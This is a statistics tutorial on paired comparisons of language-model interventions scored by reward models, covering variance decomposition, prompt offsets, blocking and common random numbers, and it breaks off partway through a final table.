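# Paired reward comparisons: scoring two conditions on the same prompts with the same random draws

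## Reward scores and why they differ between prompts

A paired reward comparison tests whether a change to a language model makes its answers better or worse. The original and changed models answer the same questions, a separate model scores every answer, and the experimenter compares the two scores on each question. Scores vary a great deal between questions. Both versions may score high on one question and low on another, while the change under test moves each score only slightly. This variation can easily hide a small change if the experimenter compares only the two average scores. How much pairing helps depends on how large the variation is and how much of it comes from the questions themselves.

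### Prompts, responses and reward models

A prompt is the text a user sends to a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. The model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different responses. The program makes these picks with a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, called the sampling seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers that look random.

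A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward score. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes the usual way to build one. Developers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and remove its last component, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each of some 50,000 vocabulary items. They replace it with a component that outputs a single number, then train the whole model on records of human choices between two responses, so that the preferred response gets the higher score. Developers use the scores to train language models, pick the best of several candidate responses and filter training data. Some teams instead ask a general-purpose language model to rate responses on a scale. Those ratings also count as reward scores in the arithmetic below.

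The intervention is the change being tested. One of the simplest is a new system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's prompt. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, search for system prompts that raise a model's accuracy without changing its weights. Other interventions include retraining the model and replacing the reward model. Every comparison has two conditions, condition 0 (the baseline) and condition 1 (with the intervention).

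### Notation

Y_a(x,u) is the reward score under condition a on prompt x with random draws u. The draws u cover all the random choices that affect the score, including any sampling a language model judge uses to produce its rating.

Averaging over u removes the randomness of a single run and gives m_a(x), the average score that condition a earns on prompt x. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, call this quantity the expected reward. They estimate it by sampling 32 responses to each prompt and averaging their scores.

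The prompt-level effect is the change in that average on one prompt:

d(x) = m_1(x) − m_0(x)

The experiment is meant to estimate the average effect D, which is the mean of d(x) over the population of prompts. An instruction to answer briefly might have a positive d(x) on a request for a capital city and a negative one on a request for a detailed essay. D averages over both kinds of prompt in proportion to how often they occur in the population.

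Three variances describe the spread around these averages:

- B_a, the between-prompt variance, is the variance of m_a(x) across prompts.
- W_a, the sampling variance, is the variance of Y_a(x,u) on a fixed prompt due to the random draws, averaged over prompts.
- V_d, the effect variation, is the variance of d(x) across prompts.

The first two add up to the total variance of the scores in one condition. To see why, pick a prompt at random, draw one response, and let M_a be the mean score over everything. The score's distance from M_a splits into two pieces:

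Y_a(x,u) − M_a = [m_a(x) − M_a] + [Y_a(x,u) − m_a(x)]

Now square both sides and average. The first bracket squared averages to B_a and the second squared averages to W_a. The cross term is zero, because on any given prompt the first bracket is a constant while the second averages to zero over u. Hence

Var(Y_a) = B_a + W_a

The ratio B_a / (B_a + W_a) is the between-prompt share, the fraction of the score variance that comes from the prompts. V_d sits outside this sum because it compares two conditions. It connects to the between-prompt variances through the covariance of the two sets of prompt averages:

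V_d = B_0 + B_1 − 2 Cov(m_0(x), m_1(x))

If prompts that score well at baseline also score well under the intervention, the covariance is large and V_d is small, even when B_0 and B_1 are both large.

### A running example

The calculations all use the invented numbers below. Scores are in units of the standard deviation of all baseline scores, so the total variance in condition 0 is 1.

| Quantity | Condition 0 | Condition 1 |
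|---|---|---|
| Between-prompt variance, B_a | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Sampling variance, W_a | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The average effect is D = 0.05 and the effect variation is V_d = 0.02.

Two baseline responses typically differ by about 1.4 units when their prompts are chosen at random (the square root of twice the total variance), and by about 0.63 when they answer the same prompt. The intervention raises the average score by 0.05, which is much smaller than either difference. Putting B_0, B_1 and V_d into the covariance formula gives Cov(m_0(x), m_1(x)) = 0.80, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99 between the two conditions' prompt averages, so the intervention barely changes the prompts' ranking.

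The intervention helps on some prompts and hurts on others. The standard deviation of d(x) is the square root of 0.02, or about 0.14, which is nearly three times D. If d(x) follows a bell curve, the intervention lowers the average score on roughly 36 percent of prompts, even though it raises the average across all prompts.

The effects of real interventions also vary between prompts. Gao and colleagues compared system prompts on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and found that instructions that helped on one problem could hurt on another, so the system prompts looked more alike as the set of problems grew. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the same kind of variation between models by sending each prompt to the model with the highest predicted reward for it. This beat sending all prompts in a category to the model with the best average there. It could not have done so if the gap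 between two models were the same on every prompt within a category.

### The prompt offset

Part of B_a may have no meaning at all. The reason lies in how most reward models learn.

The standard training method assumes that each response has a score and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the two scores. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt x, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance of the observed choice at

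e^{r(x,y⁺)} / (e^{r(x,y⁺)} + e^{r(x,y⁻)}) = σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

where r(x,y) is the reward score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which amounts to minimising the loss

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ) ]

with the average E running over the recorded pairs. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and replace r(x,y) by r(x,y) + c(x) everywhere. Inside the loss, the difference becomes

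[r(x,y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x,y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)

and c(x) has gone. Scores of 2 and 1 for the two responses give a preference probability of σ(1), about 0.73, and scores of 102 and 101 give exactly the same. The loss is identical, and so is every ranking of responses to one prompt. The constant c(x) is the prompt offset. Bradley-Terry training on pairs that share a prompt provides no information about it, so whatever offset the finished reward model has comes from elsewhere: the pretrained model it grew out of, the order of the training data, or chance.

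The offset c(x) cancels only when both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. This is common practice, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require it. If the responses come from different prompts x and x′, the term c(x) − c(x′) stays in the loss, and the recorded preferences constrain it. Training on numerical ratings also constrains the offset. For example, fitting human ratings by least squares penalizes a reward model when its average score for a prompt's responses differs from their average rating.

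As a rough experimental check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained a small reward model (1.7 billion parameters) five times with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 6,667 response pairs, changing only the training seed. On a separate set of prompts, the between-prompt share of the five models ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. Five models trained by regression on ratings of the same responses had shares between 0.43 and 0.48. The two groups used different training settings, but the Bradley-Terry models still had the higher average share when both groups used the same settings. We would expect this result if the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the offset unconstrained. It isn't proof, because the share also depends on how widely scores spread within a prompt, which can also differ between training runs.

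In the notation above, adding an offset turns m_a(x) into m_a(x) + c(x). The sampling variance W_a stays the same. The between-prompt variance becomes

B_a + Var(c) + 2 Cov(m_a, c)

which can be made as large as one likes by a suitable choice of c. Give the running example an offset with variance 3.2 that is unrelated to the prompt averages, and B_0 rises from 0.80 to 4.00 while the between-prompt share rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Nothing about the language model or its responses has changed. The prompt-level effect d(x) has not changed either, because c(x) appears in both m_1(x) and m_0(x) and drops out of their difference. D and V_d are therefore safe from the offset as long as one reward model scores both conditions. If the intervention replaces the reward model, each condition has its own offset, and the difference between the two offsets ends up in d(x).

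### Real differences between prompts

B_a may include real differences in answer quality between prompts as well as offset. Almost any competent model can name the capital of France, while most responses to an olympiad problem may be wrong, so a lower average score on the olympiad problem can reflect worse answers. The Bradley-Terry loss allows reward scores to carry this information but does not require it.

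Hasanaliyev and colleagues found that a prompt can partly predict the average reward a language model earns on it. Using 4,000 prompts on general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, they fitted a linear model that predicts this average from a numerical summary of the prompt. On the held-out half of the prompts, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance for one reward model, depending on which of five language models wrote the responses. They speculate that seeing many prompts with few responses to each may push reward models towards one common scale.

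A predictable pattern in the scores may not reflect quality, since an offset that lowered the score of every long prompt would also be easy to predict. Comparison with human ratings is a better test, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results are mixed. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Across its prompts, a reward model's average score correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58, partly because both averages were taken over the same responses. When the averages were taken over different responses to the same prompt, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. Human ratings compared with themselves in this way correlated at 0.38. Prompt averages therefore contain some information about quality, and by this measure not much less than the human ratings do.

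By contrast, the score gap between shorter and longer prompts looks much more like an offset than like a difference in difficulty. The researchers split the single-turn prompts (those with one user message and no earlier conversation) of a successor dataset, HelpSteer2, at the median length. All seventeen scorers they checked gave the longer half lower average scores, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, but human ratings showed no clear difference between the halves.

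Responses to one prompt also resemble each other in subject, format and length, and a reward model may react to those shared features, a source of between-prompt variance that fits neither description neatly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested for this effect by rescoring HelpSteer responses with one fixed instruction in place of every original prompt. For the thirteen scorers they tried, 44 to 79 percent of the variance still lay between groups of responses that had originally shared a prompt. The correlation with human ratings fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Much of the clustering therefore remains when the scorer can't see the original prompt, and what remains has little to do with quality as people judged it.

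Because of this mixture, subtracting each prompt's average score can discard useful information, as the same researchers found when they selected training data across prompts. Comparing two conditions on the same prompts is easier because it doesn't require working out which part of m_a(x) is real.

### How large the between-prompt share is in practice

Datasets with several scored responses per prompt allow an estimate of the between-prompt share. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between the scores of two different responses to the same prompt. Under the split above, the two scores have only m_a(x) in common, so their covariance is B_a, each has variance B_a + W_a, and their correlation is the between-prompt share. It is 1 when all responses to a prompt get the same score and 0 when one response's score doesn't help predict another's. Estimates can fall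 slightly below zero by chance, or because raters exaggerate the difference between two responses to the same prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated these shares at 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the HelpSteer2 validation set, and at −0.01 for the human helpfulness ratings. On HelpSteer, their estimates were 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen scorers (fifteen reward models and three language models acting as judges) and 0.26 for the human ratings. The table gives the six models' shares on both sets, with a middle column for the HelpSteer2 prompts that consist of a single user message.

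| Scorer | HelpSteer2, all prompts | HelpSteer2, single-turn | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Human ratings | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.26 |

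On HelpSteer, the gap between models and people is not a reliable measure of the arbitrary offset, because only one person rated each response and noise in the ratings lowers the human share. Correcting for that noise under four assumptions about rater reliability gives human shares of 0.32 to 0.55, the highest of which falls within the models' range. On HelpSteer2, the human share is zero and remains zero after the same correction. But the two datasets also differ in who rated the responses and how, and the study can't separate those causes.

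The share can be even higher for a judge built on a general language model. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate responses from 0 to 100 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference labels that came with the data.

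None of these figures gives W_a directly, because the responses came from several sources. Landesberg's, for example, came from two sizes of Llama model and more than one system prompt. The variance within a prompt therefore includes differences between sources as well as sampling variance, so it overstates the sampling variance of any one condition. For repeated draws from a single model, the between-prompt share should on average be somewhat higher than the published numbers. Even so, the running example's 0.80 is at the high end of the published measurements.

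### Measuring the share in a pilot

Between-prompt variance is often the larger part of the total, but not always, and the table shows that one result is a poor guide to the next. URM-LLaMa rises from 0.34 on one dataset to 0.58 on the other, while DPA-Mistral falls. The relative size of sampling noise also depends on the kind of task. Gao and colleagues drew 128 responses for every combination of system prompt and task, scoring each response 1 if correct and 0 if not. The noise from sampling responses exceeded the differences between system prompts on AIME, but was smaller than those differences on IFBench, a test of following strict formatting instructions. An experimenter who needs B_a and W_a for a particular reward model and prompt set therefore has to measure them, which takes little compute.

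The procedure for one condition goes as follows:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the set that the main experiment will use.
2. Generate K responses to each prompt with different sampling seeds, and score them all.
3. For each prompt, compute the average score and the sample variance of its K scores (dividing by K − 1).
4. Average those n variances. The result estimates W_a.
5. Compute the variance of the n prompt averages and subtract the estimate of W_a divided by K. The result estimates B_a.

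The subtraction in the last step is needed because an average of K scores still contains sampling noise, with variance W_a/K, which inflates the spread of the prompt averages. Suppose a pilot uses 100 prompts with four responses each, the within-prompt variances average 0.20, and the variance of the 100 prompt averages is 0.85. Then the estimate of B_0 is 0.85 − 0.20/4 = 0.80, and the between-prompt share is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80. Without the subtraction, the share would be 0.85/1.05, or 0.81. With two responses per prompt, the uncorrected share would be 0.90/1.10, or 0.82. The error grows when sampling noise is the larger part of the variance.

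Four hundred responses are enough for a usable answer. If scores are roughly normal, the standard error of an estimated share s is about

(1 − s)(1 + (K − 1)s) √(2 / (K(K − 1)(n − 1)))

For s = 0.80, n = 100 and K = 4, the standard error is 0.03, so the pilot places the share between about 0.75 and 0.85. For a true share of 0.50, the standard error is 0.05. Dividing the same 400 responses among 200 prompts, with two responses each, gives almost the same precision in both cases. Where scores are far from normal, resampling whole prompts with replacement and recomputing the share each time gives an interval that doesn't assume normality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this method.

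A second pilot under condition 1 is worthwhile when the intervention could change the spread of the scores. For example, lowering the sampling temperature makes the model favour its most probable tokens, which would change the spread by making responses more alike. Both pilots should use the exact score that the experiment will report, because the between-prompt share can differ even between scores from the same network. On the same HelpSteer2 responses, it was 0.51 for ArmoRM's helpfulness score and 0.81 for its combined score.

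## Comparing two conditions on the same prompts

An experimenter who can generate 500 responses per condition could use 1,000 different prompts, half in each condition, or run both conditions on the same 500 prompts. In both designs, the difference between the two average scores is an unbiased estimate of D. The estimate from shared prompts is usually much more precise, because a prompt that scores low in one condition tends to score low in the other, so most of the prompt's effect cancels in the difference.

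### The variance of one score difference

Take the design with different prompts first. The experimenter draws a prompt x for condition 0 and another prompt x′ for condition 1, and generates one response to each. The two scores are independent, so their variances add:

Var( Y_1(x′,u′) − Y_0(x,u) ) = B_0 + B_1 + W_0 + W_1

Now let both conditions answer the same prompt x, with separate random draws u and u′. Adding and subtracting the prompt averages splits the difference into three parts:

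Y_1(x,u′) − Y_0(x,u) = d(x) + [Y_1(x,u′) − m_1(x)] − [Y_0(x,u) − m_0(x)]

The first part varies from prompt to prompt with variance V_d. The two brackets are sampling noise, with variances W_1 and W_0. On any given prompt each bracket averages to zero and the two are independent of each other, so the cross terms vanish:

Var( Y_1(x,u′) − Y_0(x,u) ) = V_d + W_0 + W_1

Pairing therefore replaces B_0 + B_1 with V_d = B_0 + B_1 − 2 Cov(m_0(x), m_1(x)). The reduction is twice the covariance of the two conditions' prompt averages.

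The table shows this calculation for the running example and for a noisier version with the same total variance, half of which comes from sampling.

| | Running example | Noisier version |
|---|---|---|
| B_0 and B_1 | 0.80 and 0.82 | 0.50 and 0.52 |
| W_0 and W_1 | 0.20 each | 0.50 each |
| V_d | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Variance with different prompts | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Variance with the same prompts | 0.42 | 1.02 |
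| Ratio | 4.8 | 2.0 |

With 500 responses per condition, the standard error of the estimated effect is √(variance/500). In the running example, using the same prompts for both conditions lowers it from 0.064 to 0.029. An experiment with different prompts would need 4.8 times as many responses to reach the same standard error. In the noisier version, it would need only twice as many, even though the intervention has the same effect.

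The gain from pairing depends on ρ, the correlation between the two conditions' scores on the same prompt. If the two total variances are equal, the paired variance is (1 − ρ) times the unpaired one. Sampling noise limits ρ, so even an intervention with no effect would give a ρ no higher than the between-prompt share of the variance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found shares of 0.34 to 0.65 for reward models, which would cap the gain at a factor of 1.5 to 2.9, or somewhat more when all the responses come from a single model.

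The prompt offset cancels in the paired design, but an offset with variance 3.2 would raise the running example's unpaired variance from 2.02 to 8.42.

Pairing can also make the comparison less precise, but only if the covariance is negative, meaning that prompts with high scores in one condition tend to have low scores in the other. This might happen with a model trained only on mathematics and a model trained only on poetry, but it almost certainly won't happen with two versions of one model that have slightly different system prompts.

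### Ten scores analysed two ways

The next table shows the cancellation on five invented prompts. Each score is an average over many responses, so the scores have almost no sampling noise, and the effect is steadier than in the running example. With only one response per prompt, five prompts would be far too few.

| Prompt | Condition 0 | Condition 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 1.30 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
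| Email to a landlord | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| News summary | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Database query | −0.60 | −0.56 | 0.04 |
| Olympiad problem | −1.25 | −1.22 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

The two averages and their standard deviations alone show no sign of an effect. The averages differ by 0.05, while the scores in each column are spread over more than 2.5 units. The unpaired standard error is 0.63, about thirteen times the effect. The five paired differences in the last column are all positive and close to 0.05. The standard error of their average is 0.0105, so the average is 4.8 standard errors above zero.

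Both analyses use the same ten scores and give the same estimate, 0.05, but the unpaired formula leaves out the covariance, so its standard error is too large and its confidence interval too wide. An analyst who runs both conditions on the same prompts can therefore still lose the benefit of pairing by using the unpaired formula. The usual result is a missed effect (a type II error). The documentation for vitals, a tidyverse package for evaluating language models, includes the same warning.

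In the running example, the unpaired formula overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2. With about 1,320 shared prompts, a paired test at the 5 percent level would detect the effect 80 percent of the time, while an unpaired test on the same scores would detect it about 7 percent of the time. The unpaired test would also produce false alarms much less often than the nominal 5 percent, but that doesn't help when the intervention works.

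### Blocking, prompt averages and regression

Pairing is a special case of blocking, a method long used in field trials. Soil quality varies across a field, so the experimenter divides the field into blocks of similar soil and grows every crop variety in every block. Soil differences between blocks then don't affect comparisons within a block. Here each prompt is a block and the conditions are the varieties.

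*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applies blocking to any number of models. Each score is the sum of an overall mean, a model effect, a question effect and a residual. An analysis of variance removes the question effect and tests whether the models differ by more than the residuals would explain. With two models, the test statistic is the square of the paired t-statistic, so the two tests always agree.

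He tried the method on six open models with about 7 billion parameters, using 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Blocking by question raised the F-statistic for differences among the models from 2.90 to 4.45 and lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005. The gain was smaller for individual pairs of models. The standard error of a difference fell from roughly 0.016 to 0.013, and the same 5 of the 15 pairs were significant with or without blocking.

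Each block has to be a single question. The first model had a random effect for each of the 14 subject areas but none for each question, and its standard error of 0.0157 was close to the unpaired value. Adding the question effect reduced the standard error to 0.0130. An experimenter who groups prompts only into "coding" and "chat" would probably also lose most of the benefit of pairing.

Subtracting each prompt's average score from its two scores gives the same result as taking the paired difference. If the scores on a prompt are Y_0 and Y_1, the centred scores are −(Y_1 − Y_0)/2 and +(Y_1 − Y_0)/2, so their difference is still Y_1 − Y_0. But each centred score is the negative of the other, so N prompts supply only N separate numbers. If an analyst treated the centred scores as two independent samples, the unpaired formula would put the variance of the mean difference at half its true value,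 and a nominal 5 percent test would give false alarms about 17 percent of the time.

The average can also come from separate reference responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used twelve per prompt in their data-selection tests on HelpSteer. The reference average helps when the conditions answer different prompts, but it cancels out in a paired comparison. With twelve baseline responses per prompt as references, the unpaired variance in the running example would fall from 2.02 to 0.45, close to the paired 0.42. However, the experimenter would have to generate and score 24 extra responses for every two prompts.

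Regression on a baseline score generalises all this by estimating from the data how much of the baseline to subtract. Plain pairing subtracts the whole baseline score, a coefficient of 1. If both conditions ran on the same prompts and nothing else is known, no other coefficient can improve the estimate of D. The regression corrects for the difference between the baseline average on these prompts and the overall baseline average, and without other baseline data that difference is zero.

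A different coefficient does better when there are extra baseline scores. Suppose a team has already scored baseline responses to P prompts and runs the intervention on a random N of them. Write A for the baseline average over all P prompts, and Ȳ_0 and Ȳ_1 for the two averages over the N shared prompts. The estimate is

(Ȳ_1 − A) − b(Ȳ_0 − A)

and the coefficient that minimises its variance is

b = Cov(Y_0, Y_1) / Var(Y_0)

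With independent draws, the best coefficient in the running example is 0.80/1.00 = 0.80. It is below 1 because the baseline scores contain sampling noise unrelated to the intervention's scores, and subtracting the whole baseline score adds all of that noise to the estimate. The variance becomes 0.38/N + 0.04/P, compared with 0.42/N for plain pairing. With N = 500 and P = 10,000, this is a 9 percent reduction. In the noisier version, the best coefficient is 0.50 and the reduction is 23 percent.

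The choice of coefficient matters more when the experimenter can run only one condition on each prompt, as in live conversations where the user's next message depends on the reply. One logged baseline response per prompt can serve as the covariate. In the running example, subtracting its score in full cuts the variance of a difference from 2.02 to 0.82, and a coefficient of 0.80 cuts it to 0.74. In the noisier version, full subtraction leaves the variance at 2.02, while a coefficient of 0.50 cuts it to 1.52. The best coefficient also moves away from 1 when the intervention stretches or compresses the scores, for example by raising high scores more than low ones. An analyst can estimate the coefficient b from a pilot, or from the experiment itself if it has hundreds of prompts.

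### Gains measured on benchmarks

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the usual starting point for paired analysis of language models. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population, and writes each score as the model's average on that question plus random noise. The noise is independent between models, so only the averages can covary. The paired variance is then the unpaired variance minus 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two models' averages on a question and n is the number of questions. This is the derivation above in different symbols. The reduction requires no extra responses, and Miller recommends that technical reports give paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

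His worked example has an error. He takes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, have no sampling noise and correlate at 0.5, and concludes that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. His own formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, so pairing halves the variance. The error carries over to his sample-size illustration, where 969 questions should be about 727. His argument still holds, and the correction strengthens the case for pairing.

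Real correlations are often near that value. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. At those correlations, pairing removes 30 to 70 percent of the variance if the two conditions have similar variances.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain on 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. For every pair, a paired test needed fewer questions than an unpaired one, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39, with a median of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula in Miller's paper is a paired one.) The factors closely followed the textbook value of 1/(1 − ρ). The running example's factor of 4.8 is near the top of the range, and the noisier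 version's 2.0 is close to the median.

Most of these figures compare different models. Prompt difficulty should be more similar for two versions of one model, so V_d should be smaller, but the sampling noise remains. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) instead compares scorers. Pairs of language model judges rated the same responses, and the paired standard error was a median of 0.45 times the value for independent ratings. Because the judges share the responses as well as the prompts, noise from generating the responses largely cancels too. An experiment that changes the model's instructions produces new responses, so with independent draws this noise doesn't cancel.

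### Noise that remains after pairing

The next step depends on how much of the remaining variance is sampling noise, which averaging over more responses per prompt can reduce. With K responses per prompt in each condition, the paired variance is V_d + (W_0 + W_1)/K. At K = 4, the running example's paired variance falls from 0.42 to 0.12. Without pairing, the same extra responses only reduce the variance from 2.02 to 1.72, because they don't reduce the between-prompt variance, the larger source of noise that pairing removes.

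In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found this pattern across many benchmarks by analysing every pair of models with similar accuracy. Wang's "prediction noise" is what this report calls sampling noise, and Wang's "data noise" after pairing is V_d. One example is a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
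|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many responses | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one response | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

(Wang's own table has 12 in the first row because it uses the rounded standard error, while the accompanying calculation gives 11.) The last column is the smallest observed gap that would reach significance. A true gap of that size would pass the test only about half the time, so a reliable experiment needs a larger effect or more problems.

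Pairing alone saves about 3 points, as does averaging alone, and using both saves at least 7. Wang notes that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models gives unpaired intervals of around ±7 points, and that many of the differences in its table are too small to detect with intervals that wide. Readers can't calculate the paired intervals without question-level scores or the correlations between models.

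Wang also offers the rule of thumb that, on benchmarks scored right or wrong, the paired variance of the difference between two models is about the same as one model's own variance, p(1 − p) at accuracy p. Pairing then halves the variance, which fits Kotawala's median of 2.15. Wang explains this by assuming that both models have the same chance of success on each question, and that these chances follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most questions near 0 or 1. Under that distribution, exactly half of each model's variance comes from differences between questions and half from sampling noise. Pairing removes the first half and leaves both models' sampling noise, which adds up to p(1 − p). Apart from a little effect variation, this setup matches the noisier version of the running example.

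Wang found that at ordinary sampling temperatures of 0.7 to 1, the sampling noise left after pairing was usually larger than the question noise. On the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500, with about 1,000 responses each, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of that from sampling. It was about a sixth for two training runs from the same starting checkpoint, tested on the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one response per task, the paired difference between these runs was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5. At that one-sixth ratio, five independent responses per task would raise it to about 3.6, so averaging checkpoints seems to have worked almost as well as repeated sampling, although the models were still training between checkpoints.

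One exception is CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can work out what short programs do. Sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, but the total hardly changed. This agrees with Miller's advice not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. He gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always picks its more likely answer, so every score is fixed at 0 or 1. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and sampling more responses can't reduce that variance. Changing the temperature also changes the model being tested.

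All of Wang's data are correctness scores, and Wang leaves open whether the findings extend to other kinds. They may not extend to reward models, because the chance of success on a question fixes the sampling variance of a right-or-wrong score, while the sampling variance of a reward score can be large or small at any average. In the running example, Wang's rule would predict a paired variance of about 1.00, more than twice the actual 0.42, though it would be almost exactly right in the noisier version. Language model judges add noise of their own. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, and on average 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Repeating the judging can reduce that part of W_a without new responses.

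A pilot that covers both conditions can measure V_d for the reward model being used. The estimate is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two average scores, minus (W_0 + W_1)/K, with W_0 and W_1 also estimated from the pilot. In the running example with K = 4, the differences would have a variance of 0.12, of which 0.10 is sampling noise, leaving 0.02 for V_d. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be six times as large. Wang saw the same problem on MATH500, where the uncorrected estimate from five responses per question was off by about 70 percent even with 2,000 resampled questions. With 100 prompts, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, so a pilot of that size can show that sampling noise dominates but can't estimate V_d precisely.

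## Giving both conditions the same random draws

Averaging over more responses reduces the sampling noise that remains after pairing, but each extra response takes more compute. A technique called common random numbers can reduce the same noise without extra responses. The experimenter gives both conditions the same random draws u as well as the same prompt. If a lucky draw raises the score in both conditions, its effect cancels in the difference, much as the prompt's difficulty does.

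### Origins in simulation

The technique comes from Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by playing a game of chance many times and averaging the results. *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* (Kahn and Marshall, 1953) discusses three general ways to get the same accuracy from fewer plays, the first of which is "correlation of samples".

Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, explain the idea with a casino owner who is considering swapping the roles of 3 and 4 in a dice game. Under the existing rules, a player who opens with a 3 loses at once, while a player who opens with a 4 keeps throwing and wins if another 4 comes up before a 7. Kahn and Mann advise the owner to simulate one set of throws and apply both sets of rules to it. Most games then end the same way under both and contribute zero to the difference in revenue. If he simulated separate games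 for each set of rules, he would have to find a small difference between two large, fluctuating revenues.

The source gives no figures, but we can calculate how many fewer games the owner needs with shared throws. With one-dollar bets at even odds, the new rules earn the house an extra 1/36 of a dollar per game. The variance of the difference is about 2.00 with separate throws and 0.17 with shared throws, so sharing throws gives the same precision with about a twelfth as many games.

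In Kahn and Mann's military example, two bombing strategies send out different numbers of aircraft, so they use up random numbers at different rates. If both simulations read from one list in order, they soon get out of step, and a number that sets the weather in one campaign may determine whether a bomb hits in the other. Kahn and Mann suggest reserving random numbers for each type of event. They add that the degree of success should always rise, or always fall, with the random number, so that a given number helps both strategies or hurts both.

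If both outputs are increasing functions of the same independent draws, their covariance can't be negative, so sharing the draws can't increase the variance of the difference. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) builds on this condition. Under mild extra assumptions, no other way of linking each draw to its counterpart gives a lower variance. Without the condition, sharing draws can increase the variance, as it did in a simulated inventory system described in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* (1979), where it made the outputs negatively correlated.

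Glasserman and Yao also point out that "the same random numbers" is a loose description, because a suitable transformation of one shared random number can give two outputs any joint behaviour, from perfect agreement to none. The gain therefore depends on the rule that turns draws into outcomes, which in a language model is the method for picking each token.

### The variance with shared prompts and draws

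As before, the difference between the two scores on a prompt consists of d(x) and each condition's sampling noise, and neither noise term is correlated with d(x). But both noise terms now depend on the same u, so they can be correlated with each other. The within-prompt covariance C is the average over prompts of

Cov_u( Y_0(x,u), Y_1(x,u) )

where the subscript means that only the draws vary while the prompt stays fixed. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so

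Var( Y_1(x,u) − Y_0(x,u) ) = V_d + W_0 + W_1 − 2C

The estimate of D stays unbiased whatever the value of C. Each condition, taken alone, produces the same distribution of responses as it would with its own draws. Sharing changes only which responses the experimenter compares. (The win rate is different, because it can depend on how the responses are matched.)

Suppose that C = 0.10 in the running example. The sampling variances are both 0.20, so this corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of 0.5.

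| Design | Variance of one difference | Standard error with 500 responses per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 2.02 | 0.064 |
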